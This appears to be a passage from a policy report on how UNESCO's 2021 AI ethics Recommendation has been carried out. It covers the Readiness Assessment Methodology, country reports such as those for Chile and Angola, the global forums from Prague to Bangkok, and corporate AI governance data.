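# How UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has been carried out

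## What states agreed to in 2021, and how UNESCO set out to measure readiness

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is an international text on how governments should steer the development and use of AI. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021. UNESCO is a specialised UN agency, founded in 1945, that works for peace through cooperation in education, science and culture. It had 193 members when they adopted the text. The United States had left some years earlier and only observed the negotiations. It rejoined in July 2023, after a vote that Wong reported in the South China Morning Post as 132 to 10, bringing membership to 194. Washington has since announced another withdrawal, its third, according to Terra Daily. A withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after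 a member gives notice.

That rule comes from UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), which also distinguishes recommendations from conventions. A convention is a treaty that must pass by a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where each member has one vote, and it binds the states that then ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority and is what lawyers call soft law, meaning that no state has to follow its content.

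A recommendation still carries some procedural duties. Every member must submit it to its competent authorities within a year of the close of the General Conference session, and must report to UNESCO on what it has done, at times and in a manner that the Conference decides. UNESCO's constitution requires this report even from states that have applied none of the text. There is no penalty for failing to report, and although members can lose their vote over unpaid dues, they can't lose it for ignoring a recommendation.

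### The text

UNESCO's General Conference mandated work on the text in November 2019. Twenty-four independent experts wrote a first draft in the spring of 2020, and member states took over the draft after a public consultation. In April and June 2021, 102 member states took part in two online sessions, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Between the sessions, delegates worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

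The published version of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs. It covers systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", but gives no permanent definition of AI because any definition would become outdated. Its four core values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and life in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The last draws on the African philosophy of Ubuntu, in which a person is a person through other people.

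Ten principles turn the values into rules of conduct. They cover proportionality and doing no harm, safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, sustainability, privacy and data protection, human oversight, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, public awareness and literacy, and governance that involves many parties and adapts over time. More than half of the Recommendation's paragraphs deal with eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, economy and labour, and health.

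The instructions in these areas vary considerably in weight. States should not grant AI systems legal personality, and should set aside public money for schemes that keep women and girls from being left out of the digital economy. They should also encourage museums to use AI to highlight their collections. The Recommendation mostly uses "should", and sometimes the weaker "are encouraged to" or "may wish to consider". It uses "must" mainly when restating duties that states already have under human rights law.

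### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The sentence that drew most attention closes paragraph 26, under the principle of proportionality. Most of that paragraph sets conditions for any use of AI. The method should suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights and rest on sound science, and a human should take the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake. Then comes the clause itself: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". (Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly.)

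In a summary brochure, UNESCO (2023) presented this as the first provision of its kind in an international normative instrument. Press reports went further. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* called the clause a ban, and Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* described it as the first time China had agreed in an international forum to end pervasive, AI-powered mass surveillance.

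Under the Recommendation, AI systems "should" not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but states apply the text voluntarily. It defines neither practice, so a government can maintain that its own programme is ordinary policing. It also sets out no procedure for shutting such a system down. The closest provision is paragraph 57, under which public authorities should assess their own AI systems and prohibit any use that would violate the state's human rights obligations, which leaves each state to judge its own conduct.

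### Voluntary application, and who monitors

Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis" late in the negotiations. Several delegations thought them redundant in a non-binding document but accepted them. Delegates later declined to weaken the passage on business enterprises much, partly because the preceding paragraph already included "voluntary basis". When Russia and Iran wanted to tie the paragraph on open data to domestic legislation, a large majority replied that the text was not binding anyway. States seem to have accepted some of the Recommendation's more ambitious wording because it did not bind them.

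The states made themselves mainly responsible for monitoring. Under paragraph 131, each state should "credibly and transparently monitor and evaluate" its policies on AI ethics, according to its own conditions and constitution, using both quantitative and qualitative evidence. Paragraph 134 adds mechanisms that states "may wish to consider", such as an ethics commission or an AI ethics observatory. The Recommendation left the General Conference to decide when states should report to UNESCO and what their reports should cover. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said at the adoption that the organisation would ask members "to report regularly on their progress and practices", according to Computer Weekly.

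UNESCO's own tasks are more concrete. It was to develop three methods: one to assess how ready a country is, one to assess the ethical impact of AI technologies, and one to evaluate whether AI ethics policies are effective and efficient, both before and after they are introduced. It was also to collect and share data and good practice. UNESCO later described the first two methods as the core pillars of implementation, but not the third, the one that would show whether a policy had worked.

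Participation is voluntary. In paragraph 49, UNESCO undertakes to develop the readiness methodology for "interested Member States", and the word "interested" was added during the negotiations. Russia still asked that both tools be available only "upon request", called the monitoring section premature, and argued that evaluation was outside UNESCO's role. UNESCO recorded that many states disagreed, pointing out that "interested" already meant it would work only with countries that wanted it to. Because the countries with readiness reports chose to be assessed, they cannot be treated as representative of all member states.

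### Doubts at the time of adoption

Some of the states that adopted paragraph 26 were already using AI for the surveillance it rejects, often against minorities and dissidents, according to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*, a news agency report of 26 November 2021. UNESCO officials named none of these states but acknowledged "difficult conversations" before the text was agreed. Computer Weekly cited a comparative study, published a month before the adoption, which found that the governments of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan were all using digital technologies to spy on citizens illegally. It also reported that Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ had unlawfully analysed phone, internet and email records. The South China Morning Post pointed to China, which had 16 of the 20 most heavily surveilled cities in one ranking.

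This evidence is uneven on AI specifically. The African study covered AI-based monitoring of internet and mobile traffic, but GCHQ has never confirmed exactly how it uses AI, and a ranking of cities by surveillance shows little about the software behind the cameras. The evidence does show that several members had mass surveillance programmes when they accepted the clause, and the Recommendation gave nobody the power to make them stop.

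Journalists at the Paris presentation raised the agreement's lack of binding force. According to IPS, officials answered that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. The reported answer did not address whether states would comply.

Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation that had followed the drafting, published a more detailed critique in April 2021, *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*. GPD objected to the use of an ethical framework at all. It argued that human rights law already covers most of the harms in question, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and that a separate set of ethical terms could let governments avoid their obligations. It also counted around 100 policy recommendations with no order of priority, with impact assessment and human oversight listed alongside advice on museums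 and digital training for artists.

The negotiators met part of this. *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), GPD's August follow-up on the final text, found it much better grounded in human rights law and welcomed the surveillance clause. GPD still thought the wording on human oversight was too weak. The text says only that life and death decisions should stay with people, whereas GPD wanted a human decision wherever an AI system might produce legal effects or seriously affect someone's rights. GPD also complained that the drafters had left terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies undefined, which leaves each government free to supply its own meaning.

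GPD's remaining concern was the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), UNESCO's planned tool for examining individual AI systems. GPD thought the EIA could become a common standard for states and companies, but could also distract from assessments based purely on human rights. The Recommendation offers some protection against that. Under paragraph 50, any impact assessment should identify effects on human rights, and paragraph 48 lists human rights tools alongside ethical ones. But an agency or company with limited time may well do only one assessment, and the Recommendation doesn't specify which one it should be.

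GPD also made the best case for taking the text seriously. No global treaty on AI existed in 2021 and none was expected soon, so GPD expected many governments looking for guidance to turn to soft law. UNESCO's standing as a UN agency would give the text authority, and states could cite it in other negotiations even if they had not applied it at home. The more advanced efforts of the time, in the European Union and the Council of Europe, were regional, whereas all states could take part at UNESCO. Only later national laws and policies can confirm GPD's prediction that the text would be influential.

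### How the Readiness Assessment Methodology works

UNESCO launched its two tools together in Prague in December 2022. The first, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), examines a country's laws, institutions and resources rather than individual AI products. The UNESCO secretariat wrote it with more than 20 outside experts. The fullest account is UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), which contains the whole questionnaire and, in an annex for field offices, an outline of how to run the assessment.

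An assessment starts with a request from a government or with consultations between UNESCO's headquarters and its field offices. UNESCO then seeks high-level political backing, so that ministries will cooperate, and at the same time sets up a National Stakeholder Team. Ideally this team includes a UNESCO specialist, the country's National Commission for UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy, other ministries, academics, civil society and a private-sector representative.

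The methodology is not quite consistent about who writes the report. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's support. In the annex, the team leads, and a consultant "could be hired" to coordinate it and consolidate the members' contributions. Where money is short, one consultant may serve several countries. In both versions, officials of the government under assessment help produce the findings. This gives the report's writers access to information they could not easily get from outside, but makes them somewhat less detached from the subject.

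The process opens with a national launch event, at which UNESCO trains the team and the participants agree on a work plan. The team then fills in the questionnaire. After five general questions, for instance on which ministries are responsible for AI, it has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Main subjects | One of its indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI strategy and regulation, data protection, procurement, freedom of information, redress, online speech | Whether the state has a special approval process for buying AI systems |
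| Social and cultural | Gender and rural gaps, diversity, public trust, environment, health, heritage | Whether data for training AI exist in the country's indigenous languages |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending, publications, talent, patents, curricula | Publications on AI ethics per capita |
| Economic | AI skills and jobs, company spending, investment, exports | Share of job vacancies that require AI-related skills |
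| Technical | Connectivity, electricity, standards, data centres, official statistics | Distance to the closest data centre |

The indicators are either qualitative or quantitative. The qualitative ones are mostly questions about whether a law or policy exists and what it contains. For example, "Does your country have a national AI strategy?" is followed by ten more questions, including whether the strategy refers to human rights, has a budget and provides for monitoring. The quantitative indicators come largely from existing datasets, and UNESCO can fill in many of them beforehand. Some are standard, such as the share of the population with access to electricity. Others are more unusual, such as the number of grandmasters per capita on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. A few are unreliable. In the economic dimension, for instance, the same industry code stands for securities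 brokers in one indicator and computer programming in another.

Two features of the questionnaire limit what a report can show. First, the team must repeatedly state whether anyone has assessed a law's efficacy, which is easier to answer than whether the law works. Second, no question covers whether the government uses AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The closest questions cover privacy law and whether the state tells people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. A country could complete every field without disclosing a practice that paragraph 26 rejects, unless the team chose to raise it.

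Halfway through, the team may hold a workshop to find gaps in the data. At a concluding workshop, it presents a draft report to a wider group of stakeholders for comment. The final report describes where the country stands on each dimension. It also includes a roadmap, drawn up in consultation with the government, of the institutions and rules the country needs to build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report on its online observatory. A government can later have a second assessment to track its progress.

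The methodology does not produce an overall score. It has no weights for the indicators and no threshold at which a country counts as ready, and UNESCO says the aim "is not to rank countries against each other". The questionnaire does include scores from other indexes on cybersecurity, open data and digital services, and UNESCO allows for comparison between countries on specific topics. But teams may leave questions unanswered or substitute local data that are not fully comparable. Checking whether a country has made progress since its report therefore requires reading the report and then looking for laws passed since.

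### The Ethical Impact Assessment

The EIA assesses a single AI system. The project team building or buying the system fills it in with the communities it may affect. In UNESCO's outline, they identify whom the system is most likely to harm, how, and whether anyone has set aside resources to prevent that harm. Under the Recommendation, AI developers should, as part of such an assessment, broadly test systems that pose potential risks to human rights before releasing them. Governments should adopt a regulatory framework for carrying out these assessments, particularly for public authorities. Of the two tools, the EIA is the one that could directly change how someone designs or deploys an AI system. UNESCO presents it at the RAM's concluding workshop, where the national team discusses whether to adopt it, so a country can finish its readiness report without assessing any system.

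## What the country readiness reports found and what governments did next, 2023 to 2026

### How far the assessments have spread

When UNESCO published the RAM in 2023, it was already promising to support more than 50 countries, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. Chile finished first, and UNESCO announced Chile's report as part of ongoing work with "more than fifty countries". Fourteen of them were in Latin America, according to Indice Latam's *RAM Methodology*, an article from the region's AI index. *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide* (Werner, 2024) put the total at over 55 in November 2024, and UNESCO put it at 60 in a brochure on its work that year. UNESCO (2025) gave the latest worldwide figure, over 70, in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology dated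 17 November 2025.

These totals measure participation. The 70 are countries where the RAM is "currently being implemented", which can include a government that has only just held its launch event. AI Spectrum India reported that UNESCO's Almaty office opened Kazakhstan's assessment in May 2026 before about 80 participants. Its recommendations are still to come. A finished report can also remain unavailable to the public for a while, as Egypt's did after its minister launched it in 2025.

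At least eleven countries have finished reports. Chile launched one in 2023, the Maldives, Namibia, Egypt, Cambodia and Bangladesh followed in 2025, and Laos, India, Angola and El Salvador did so in 2026. Jamaica's government has also received one. The true number is higher, since UNESCO also quotes findings from Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya, but it could still be well short of 70.

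Outside donors paid for much of the work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded a first round in four countries (Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco), a second in five and a third in six. Japan's government paid for a pilot in six countries, an extension to 12 more and a later project in another six, with a focus on Africa and small island states. The European Commission is supporting work in 18 countries, where UNESCO is also testing the Ethical Impact Assessment. These rounds add up to 57 countries, but some may be counted more than once, and UNESCO's submission does not list every country. The funding matters for interpreting the results because in many cases an assessment needed a donor as well as a willing government.

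### Chile, the longest record

Chile has had more time than any other country to act on its report, so it is the best place to look for the report's effects. UNESCO hired the Chilean consulting firm Foresight, which carried out the assessment with the Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation. A commission drawn from several ministries used the questionnaire to examine AI within the state, and about 300 people from various sectors took part in workshops in six regions. Ministry officials reviewed the resulting roadmap. Gobierno de Chile's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the country's updated AI policy, dates the assessment to June–September 2023 and the report to October.

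Chile had some of the fastest internet in the world and ranked 36th of 193 countries for online government services, but most of the gaps were in who benefited. In 2022, high-speed fixed networks accounted for 70% of access in urban areas and 10% in rural ones. Among students of science or mathematics, 38% of men and 23% of women aspired to a career in science or technology at age 30. Public spending on research and development was 0.34% of GDP in 2020.

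In the foreword to its readiness report, *Chile* (2023), UNESCO described a "pressing need" to update data protection and cybersecurity law. Ministries also lacked clear coordination on data quality and on sharing information securely. UNESCO later linked this to the absence of any policy on AI and the environment, and to how little the state knew about the effects of its technologies on children, women and sexual minorities.

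On 2 May 2024 the government presented an updated AI policy and a bill to regulate AI, with UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, in attendance. UNESCO (2024) announced both as "following UNESCO's recommendations". According to Indice Latam, the policy incorporated all of them. A comparison gives a more mixed result:

| UNESCO's recommendation | What followed in the 2024 policy or the bill |
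|---|---|
| Integrate the Recommendation fully into the policy's ethics axis | Policy: 14 new objectives on governance and ethics |
| Create regulatory sandboxes, where firms test systems under supervision | Bill: controlled testing spaces |
| Strengthen data protection and cybersecurity law | Policy: objectives kept from 2021. Bill: penalties from a future data protection agency |
| Retrain workers whose jobs AI affects | Policy: new objective |
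| Ensure that AI's environmental effects are positive | Policy: new section, including renewable energy for AI infrastructure |
| Set up a working group on AI and culture | Policy: new objective, but on using AI to preserve heritage |
| Create a specialised body to oversee AI policy | Bill: a technical advisory council, which would define the risk levels |
| Write AI strategies for municipalities | No objective in the policy |

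Chile's government marked which of the policy's objectives were new and which dated from 2021. Few governments do this, and it makes UNESCO's influence easier to trace. Of the 34 objectives, 15 are new, and 14 of those are in the governance and ethics axis, where UNESCO had asked for changes. The objectives on gender, infrastructure and research spending also match UNESCO's advice, but Chile had already adopted them in its first policy in September 2021, before both the assessment and the Recommendation.

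The report came out early enough to have caused the changes. A few months later, between January and March 2024, the government held an online consultation on its proposed actions on governance and ethics, and the minister signed the decree on 11 April. The policy also cites the assessment's data, for example on mobile subscriptions and the number of data centres. Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister at the time, told Indice Latam that the recommendations were "invaluable in focusing efforts". Her praise is weaker evidence than the citations, because she had reason to be polite about a partner.

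UNESCO probably influenced what went into the ethics axis, but Chile would very likely have revised its policy anyway. In the same foreword, UNESCO applauded the Chilean government's initiative in updating its strategy and thanked it for the invitation to assist. The government said it updated the policy because AI was developing so fast. It also had plenty of other advice. Diario Oficial's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), the decree published in the official gazette, lists an expert committee, a regional summit in Santiago, a consultation in which 640 people took part and a set of Senate working groups.

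The case that UNESCO shaped the bill is weaker. According to the minister's slides for ICARE (2024), a Chilean business organisation, members of the lower house had already introduced their own bill and heard about 100 experts over eight months. More than 100 specialists had also sat on the Senate's working groups. The government considered both efforts in writing its bill and its policy, according to the slides. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) describes the bill's central feature, a classification of AI uses into four levels of risk. This classification looks much closer to the European Union's AI Act, the first foreign example in the slides, than to anything in UNESCO's text.

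The bill is also not yet law. It entered Congress on 7 May 2024, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on it, *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (Poder Judicial, 2024). The Chamber of Deputies approved a version that merged it with the earlier parliamentary proposal (CADE Project, *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*). In December 2025 three academics at the Catholic University of Chile published a critical analysis of "tensions and limitations" in the bill's design, *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025). A Senate committee was still studying the bill on 15 June 2026, according to a business federation's weekly tracker, *Movimientos proyectos semana del 06 al 10 de julio* (CNC, 2026). More than two years after the ceremony, Chile had a revised policy in force until 2031,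 but only one chamber of Congress had passed the bill.

It is harder to establish what has changed in practice. The government promised more than 100 actions for 2026, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024), and carrying them out would be better evidence of change than adopting the policy was. The policy's most concrete project, Algoritmos Éticos (Ethical Algorithms), bears directly on how people build and use AI systems. Through it, the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez has developed guides and run pilots with nine public and private organisations. But the project can't be credited to the assessment, because its money came from the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm and Chile's national research agency, and the government lists it among the achievements that followed the 2021 policy.

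### Findings that recur across countries

In its submission of November 2025, UNESCO chose one country to illustrate each of the five dimensions:

| Dimension | Country | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Chile | Ministries lack clear coordination on data quality and sharing |
| Social and cultural | Senegal | Tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas work poorly elsewhere; women make up under 30% of students in science and technology |
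| Scientific and educational | South Africa | 15% of people have basic computer skills and 5% advanced ones, against global averages of about 44% and 7.5% |
| Economic | Indonesia | Research and development receives 0.2% of GDP; the country needs 9 million more technology workers by 2030 |
| Technical | Kenya | Internet connectivity is 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban ones; the nine data centres are mainly in Nairobi |

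Little of this is specific to AI. Kenya's rural connectivity and South Africa's computer skills would be problems even without it. The Senegalese finding is the most interesting of the five because it concerns how AI systems perform. UNESCO wrote that farming tools and environmental models trained on urban, French-language data failed in rural areas and in local languages. It did not name the tools or give error rates, so the size of the problem is unclear.

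UNESCO picked these examples for a paper on science and innovation, and they aren't a representative sample. Still, the same weaknesses appear in other reports, most clearly in data protection. The Maldives and Namibia had only draft data protection bills when their reports came out. Cambodia was still working on personal data legislation, according to the OECD's database entry for the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). Jamaica is an exception. Its government named strong data protection law among its strengths, and research and infrastructure among its gaps, in the Office of the Prime Minister's statement on receiving the report, *UNESCO Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report for Jamaica*.

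India's report, described by UNESCO (2026), covers a country that has 16% of the world's AI talent by UNESCO's count and where inventors have filed more than 86,000 AI patents since 2010. UNESCO called for a thorough review of gaps in existing legislation and for planning to keep AI from widening inequality among workers in the informal sector.

### Angola's 83 per cent

The RAM has no overall score, but people have calculated one anyway. On 30 June 2026, Angola's state news agency announced that the country was "more than 83%" prepared for the ethical and responsible adoption of AI. allAfrica published the story abroad as *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026).

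Vicente Lopes, UNESCO's national consultant for the assessment, said Angola was effectively prepared on 50.9% of the indicators his team analysed, partially prepared on 32.7% and not prepared on 16%. The headline figure of 83.6% adds the first two together, so it counts partly met indicators the same as fully met ones. Half credit for partly met indicators would lower it to about 67%.

None of these figures is the right one, because the items are unweighted, and access to electricity counts as much as a working system of redress for people harmed by an algorithm. Lopes himself said that Angola was short of skilled people, that its ministries did not coordinate well and that it had no guiding document for AI, although a law was on the way. Those gaps are hard to reconcile with the 83% figure, which on its own might lead a reader to assume that the hardest work was done.

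### What other governments did next

A report can influence a strategy only if at least a draft arrives before the strategy is settled. In Laos, the assessment began in January 2025, and the government and UNESCO launched the report at a workshop in Vientiane a year later, while officials were still drafting a national AI strategy. UNESCO (2026) presented the report as a starting point for that work. Once the strategy is published, readers can compare the two documents to see whether the report had an effect.

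In Egypt, by contrast, the strategy came first. The government launched its second national AI strategy, for 2025 to 2030, in January 2025, and the readiness report followed in September, with funding from the European Union. Even so, Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*, a newsletter item written with the help of AI, described the report's recommendations as incorporated into the strategy. Early drafts of the report may have reached those who wrote the strategy, since the same ministry worked on both. But the item also describes the report as a way to map progress under the strategy, which fits the dates better. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Launches First AI Readiness Assessment Report with UNESCO and EU Support* called it a roadmap for future reforms. The achievements in the report included a speech-to-text system for the justice sector with over 96% accuracy,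 which Egypt had before the report.

El Salvador's government had likewise built its institutions before the assessment, and for its own reasons. By the time UNESCO presented its report in 2026, the country had a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which worked with UNESCO on the assessment. The report recorded existing measures on data protection, cybersecurity and AI governance. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* also mentions AI systems already in use in public services.

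The Maldives published its report in August 2025, the first country in South Asia to do so, according to plus.mv's *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment*. UNESCO found some surprising strengths, such as rural women using the internet more than rural men. It also found serious weaknesses. The country ranked 177th of 194 on a global cybersecurity index, and 70% of schools in the outer islands lacked adequate technical support. One of the top recommendations was to finish the national AI masterplan for 2025 to 2035, which a government agency was already writing. If the masterplan appears, it will be nearly impossible to tell whether UNESCO's recommendation made a difference. The recommendation for anti-discrimination policies on AI would be a better test of the report's influence.

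Namibia's response was mostly a statement of intent. UNESCO found no formal AI regulation there and recommended specific rules and a national institute for responsible AI. Van der Walt's *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* quotes the education and innovation minister, Sanet Steenkamp, calling on the country "to move from assessment to implementation". Steenkamp listed an access to information law, the draft data protection bill and a forthcoming cybercrime bill, which all predate the report, but did not list the institute. Jamaica's government similarly promised an AI framework when it received its report, but did not say what the framework would contain.

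Bangladesh has a rarer source of evidence, an independent study of conditions around the time of its assessment. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) is dated 23 November 2025. *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad and colleagues, 2026), published two months later, examines how the country teaches AI and uses it in industry. The researchers reviewed 35 university computing programmes and interviewed 25 students, nine lecturers and 25 people working in the industry. They found that AI ethics was almost entirely absent from formal teaching, although government strategies and draft policies referred to UNESCO's Recommendation. The interviewees were not a random sample, and the study came too soon to test the report's effect, but it provides a baseline for later research.

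India's report was launched on 16 February 2026 after 18 months of work and consultation with more than 600 people. It may be easier to follow up than most because it assigns responsibility for implementation to particular institutions, so a later reviewer will know whom to ask. A second assessment would be even more informative, because the same government would answer the same questions again. Natalia González, who coordinates UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told Indice Latam to expect periodic reviews, and the third McGovern round includes money for follow-ups. Chile would be the obvious country to reassess first, because its answers from 2023 are on record.

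## Four global forums and the reports states owe, 2022 to 2026

Each readiness report covers a single country that wanted an assessment. UNESCO also has two ways of looking at its members together. The Global Forum on the Ethics of AI has brought together ministers, regulators, researchers and companies four times since 2022, each time in a different host country. Every member must also report to UNESCO on what it has done to carry out the Recommendation.

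### Prague, December 2022

The Czech government hosted the first forum on 13 December 2022, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Inria Chile, the Chilean arm of France's national computing research institute, said the attendees included officials from Argentina, Austria, Belgium, Chile, South Korea, Ecuador, Indonesia and Lithuania. The ministerial session was small, with eight countries and a Latin American development bank on the programme that ActuIA, a French AI news site, published beforehand.

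According to *First Global Forum on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the Croatian digital coalition Digitalna koalicija, the forum reviewed national efforts and identified the best regulatory practices. There was probably little to review, because states had adopted the Recommendation only a year earlier and had no common method for describing what they had done since.

UNESCO launched that method, the RAM, in Prague together with the EIA, and one of the two afternoon roundtables was about the RAM. UNESCO said member states had asked for a tool to identify "their status at specific moments of their readiness trajectory".

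By the second forum, 14 months later, UNESCO had published the RAM. Chile, whose undersecretary for science, Carolina Gainza, had attended the first forum in Prague, had finished its report. The EIA took longer, and UNESCO was still testing it in November 2025. In a 2023 brochure, UNESCO described two new networks, AI Ethics Experts Without Borders and Women 4 Ethical AI, as part of its work on implementation.

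### Kranj, February 2024

Slovenia hosted the second forum on 5 and 6 February 2024, at a congress centre near the city of Kranj. Participants discussed how to align national policies with the Recommendation and with the European Union's emerging AI law. UNESCO listed "the emphasis on reinforcing national regulatory frameworks and institutions" among the forum's main outcomes. The forum also produced a company pledge and an online observatory, which are more concrete and easier to follow up.

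Eight organisations signed the pledge: Microsoft, Mastercard, Lenovo, LG AI Research, Salesforce, Telefónica, INNIT and GSMA. They signed it "on the margins" of the forum, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Press reports usually called them eight technology companies, though GSMA is a network of mobile phone operators. The signatories did not include OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic, whose models other companies build on.

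The signatories promised to "integrate the values and principles" of the Recommendation when designing and deploying AI systems, according to UN News' *World News in Brief*. TRT World's *Microsoft, Mastercard among tech firms that vow to build 'more ethical' AI* reports that the firms were to guarantee human rights in designing, buying, selling and using AI. They were also to carry out due diligence, which meant looking for harmful effects and trying to prevent or reduce them.

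According to ITEdgeNews' *AI ethics*, Azoulay said the companies had made "the same concrete commitment" as the member states, and she asked other firms to follow. Both commitments were voluntary, though that probably isn't the similarity she meant.

UNESCO was still setting up the observatory with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. According to the Government of Slovenia's *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* (2024), it would collect readiness reports and examples of good practice, connect existing networks, and offer studies of new technology. UNESCO launched it fairly quickly, and the site, now called the Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, was already expanding in November 2024. UNESCO publishes finished readiness reports there,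 which makes evidence easier to find, but the site's completeness depends on which reports governments agree to release.

### What companies disclosed by 2026

The broadest evidence on company conduct since the Kranj forum is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). The foundation, the charitable arm of the Thomson Reuters news and information company, runs the AI Company Data Initiative, which gathers what firms disclose about their use of AI. The 94-page study came out in March 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*.

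Its sample is 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and several regions. The researchers combined public disclosures with companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The figures below on strategies and frameworks come from the UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, and the rest come from Thomson Reuters.

| Measure | Share of companies |
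|---|---|
| Have an AI strategy | 44% |
| Offer retraining for work with AI | 31% |
| Have policies to reduce AI's negative effects on workers | 14% |
| Publicly commit to an AI governance framework | About 10% |
| Carry out ethical or human rights assessments | Under 10% |
| Carry out no AI impact assessment | 72% |

The bottom two rows are the most relevant to the Recommendation, under which developers should assess effects on human rights before they release a risky system. About 28% of companies carried out an impact assessment, but most of those companies apparently did not look at ethics or human rights. They may have checked security or legal risk instead.

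Thomson Reuters presents the 72% as the share of companies that conduct no assessments. The true share is probably lower, because a study that relies heavily on public documents will also count companies that assess their systems without publishing the results. Counting published strategies can instead overstate what companies do, because a company can publish a strategy and ignore it. One of the study's main findings is that many companies publish AI strategies, but it is less clear how they put them into practice.

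Only 7% of the 1,279 Asian companies disclosed any measures to protect workers from AI-related harms, according to Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers*. Asian companies make up 43% of the sample, so they lower the overall averages. If the 7% and the 14% in the table refer to the same indicator, the share outside Asia was about 19%.

None of this shows whether the eight Kranj signatories kept their word. The headline results are averages that do not identify individual companies, so it is unclear from them whether the eight are in the sample. Even if all eight are, they make up less than 0.3% of it, so their conduct would hardly change any of the percentages. A proper test would compare each signatory's impact assessments from before and after February 2024.

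### Bangkok, June 2025

Thailand hosted the third forum from 24 to 27 June 2025. It was larger than the first, but attendance estimates vary widely. Globethics, an ethics organisation based in Geneva, reported over 1,000 stakeholders. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* gave over 1,200 participants from 88 countries. IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia that works under UNESCO's auspices, put the total at more than 2,700 people from 90 countries in *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum*. The highest figure may include people who followed online.

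The forum was supposed to "assess progress" since 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025*. It had better material for this than the forums in Prague or Kranj. Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes*, a notice for one of the sessions, says that officials, academics and business leaders would draw on results from applying the RAM in over 60 countries. Researchers also presented 36 papers, some on ethical impact assessment, and UNESCO later published the abstracts.

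The main announcements were again new initiatives. Azoulay announced in her speech a global network of the public authorities that supervise AI. She said it was meant to be a "central platform" to help policymakers and regulators develop "effective and coherent AI policies and regulations", as quoted in The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics*. She also said in the speech that UNESCO had trained over 8,000 judges and court staff in the issues AI raises in legal proceedings.

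On the forum's first day, Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, sent its head of AI, Sadia Berdaï, to a closed session about the network (CNPD, 2025). Organisers explained the network's mission and the benefits of membership, and existing members discussed what it should do first. The goal Azoulay described is to support regulators, and it does not involve them checking each other's work or UNESCO checking it.

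Saudi Arabia later joined the network at a meeting in Paris, represented by the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), according to SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Network of AI Supervisory Authorities*. This is the clearest sign that the network continued after Bangkok. But SDAIA is an unusual supervisor because it oversees the country's national work on data and AI, so it promotes the technology it would have to restrain. Members may mean quite different things by supervision, which would make a shared platform less useful to them.

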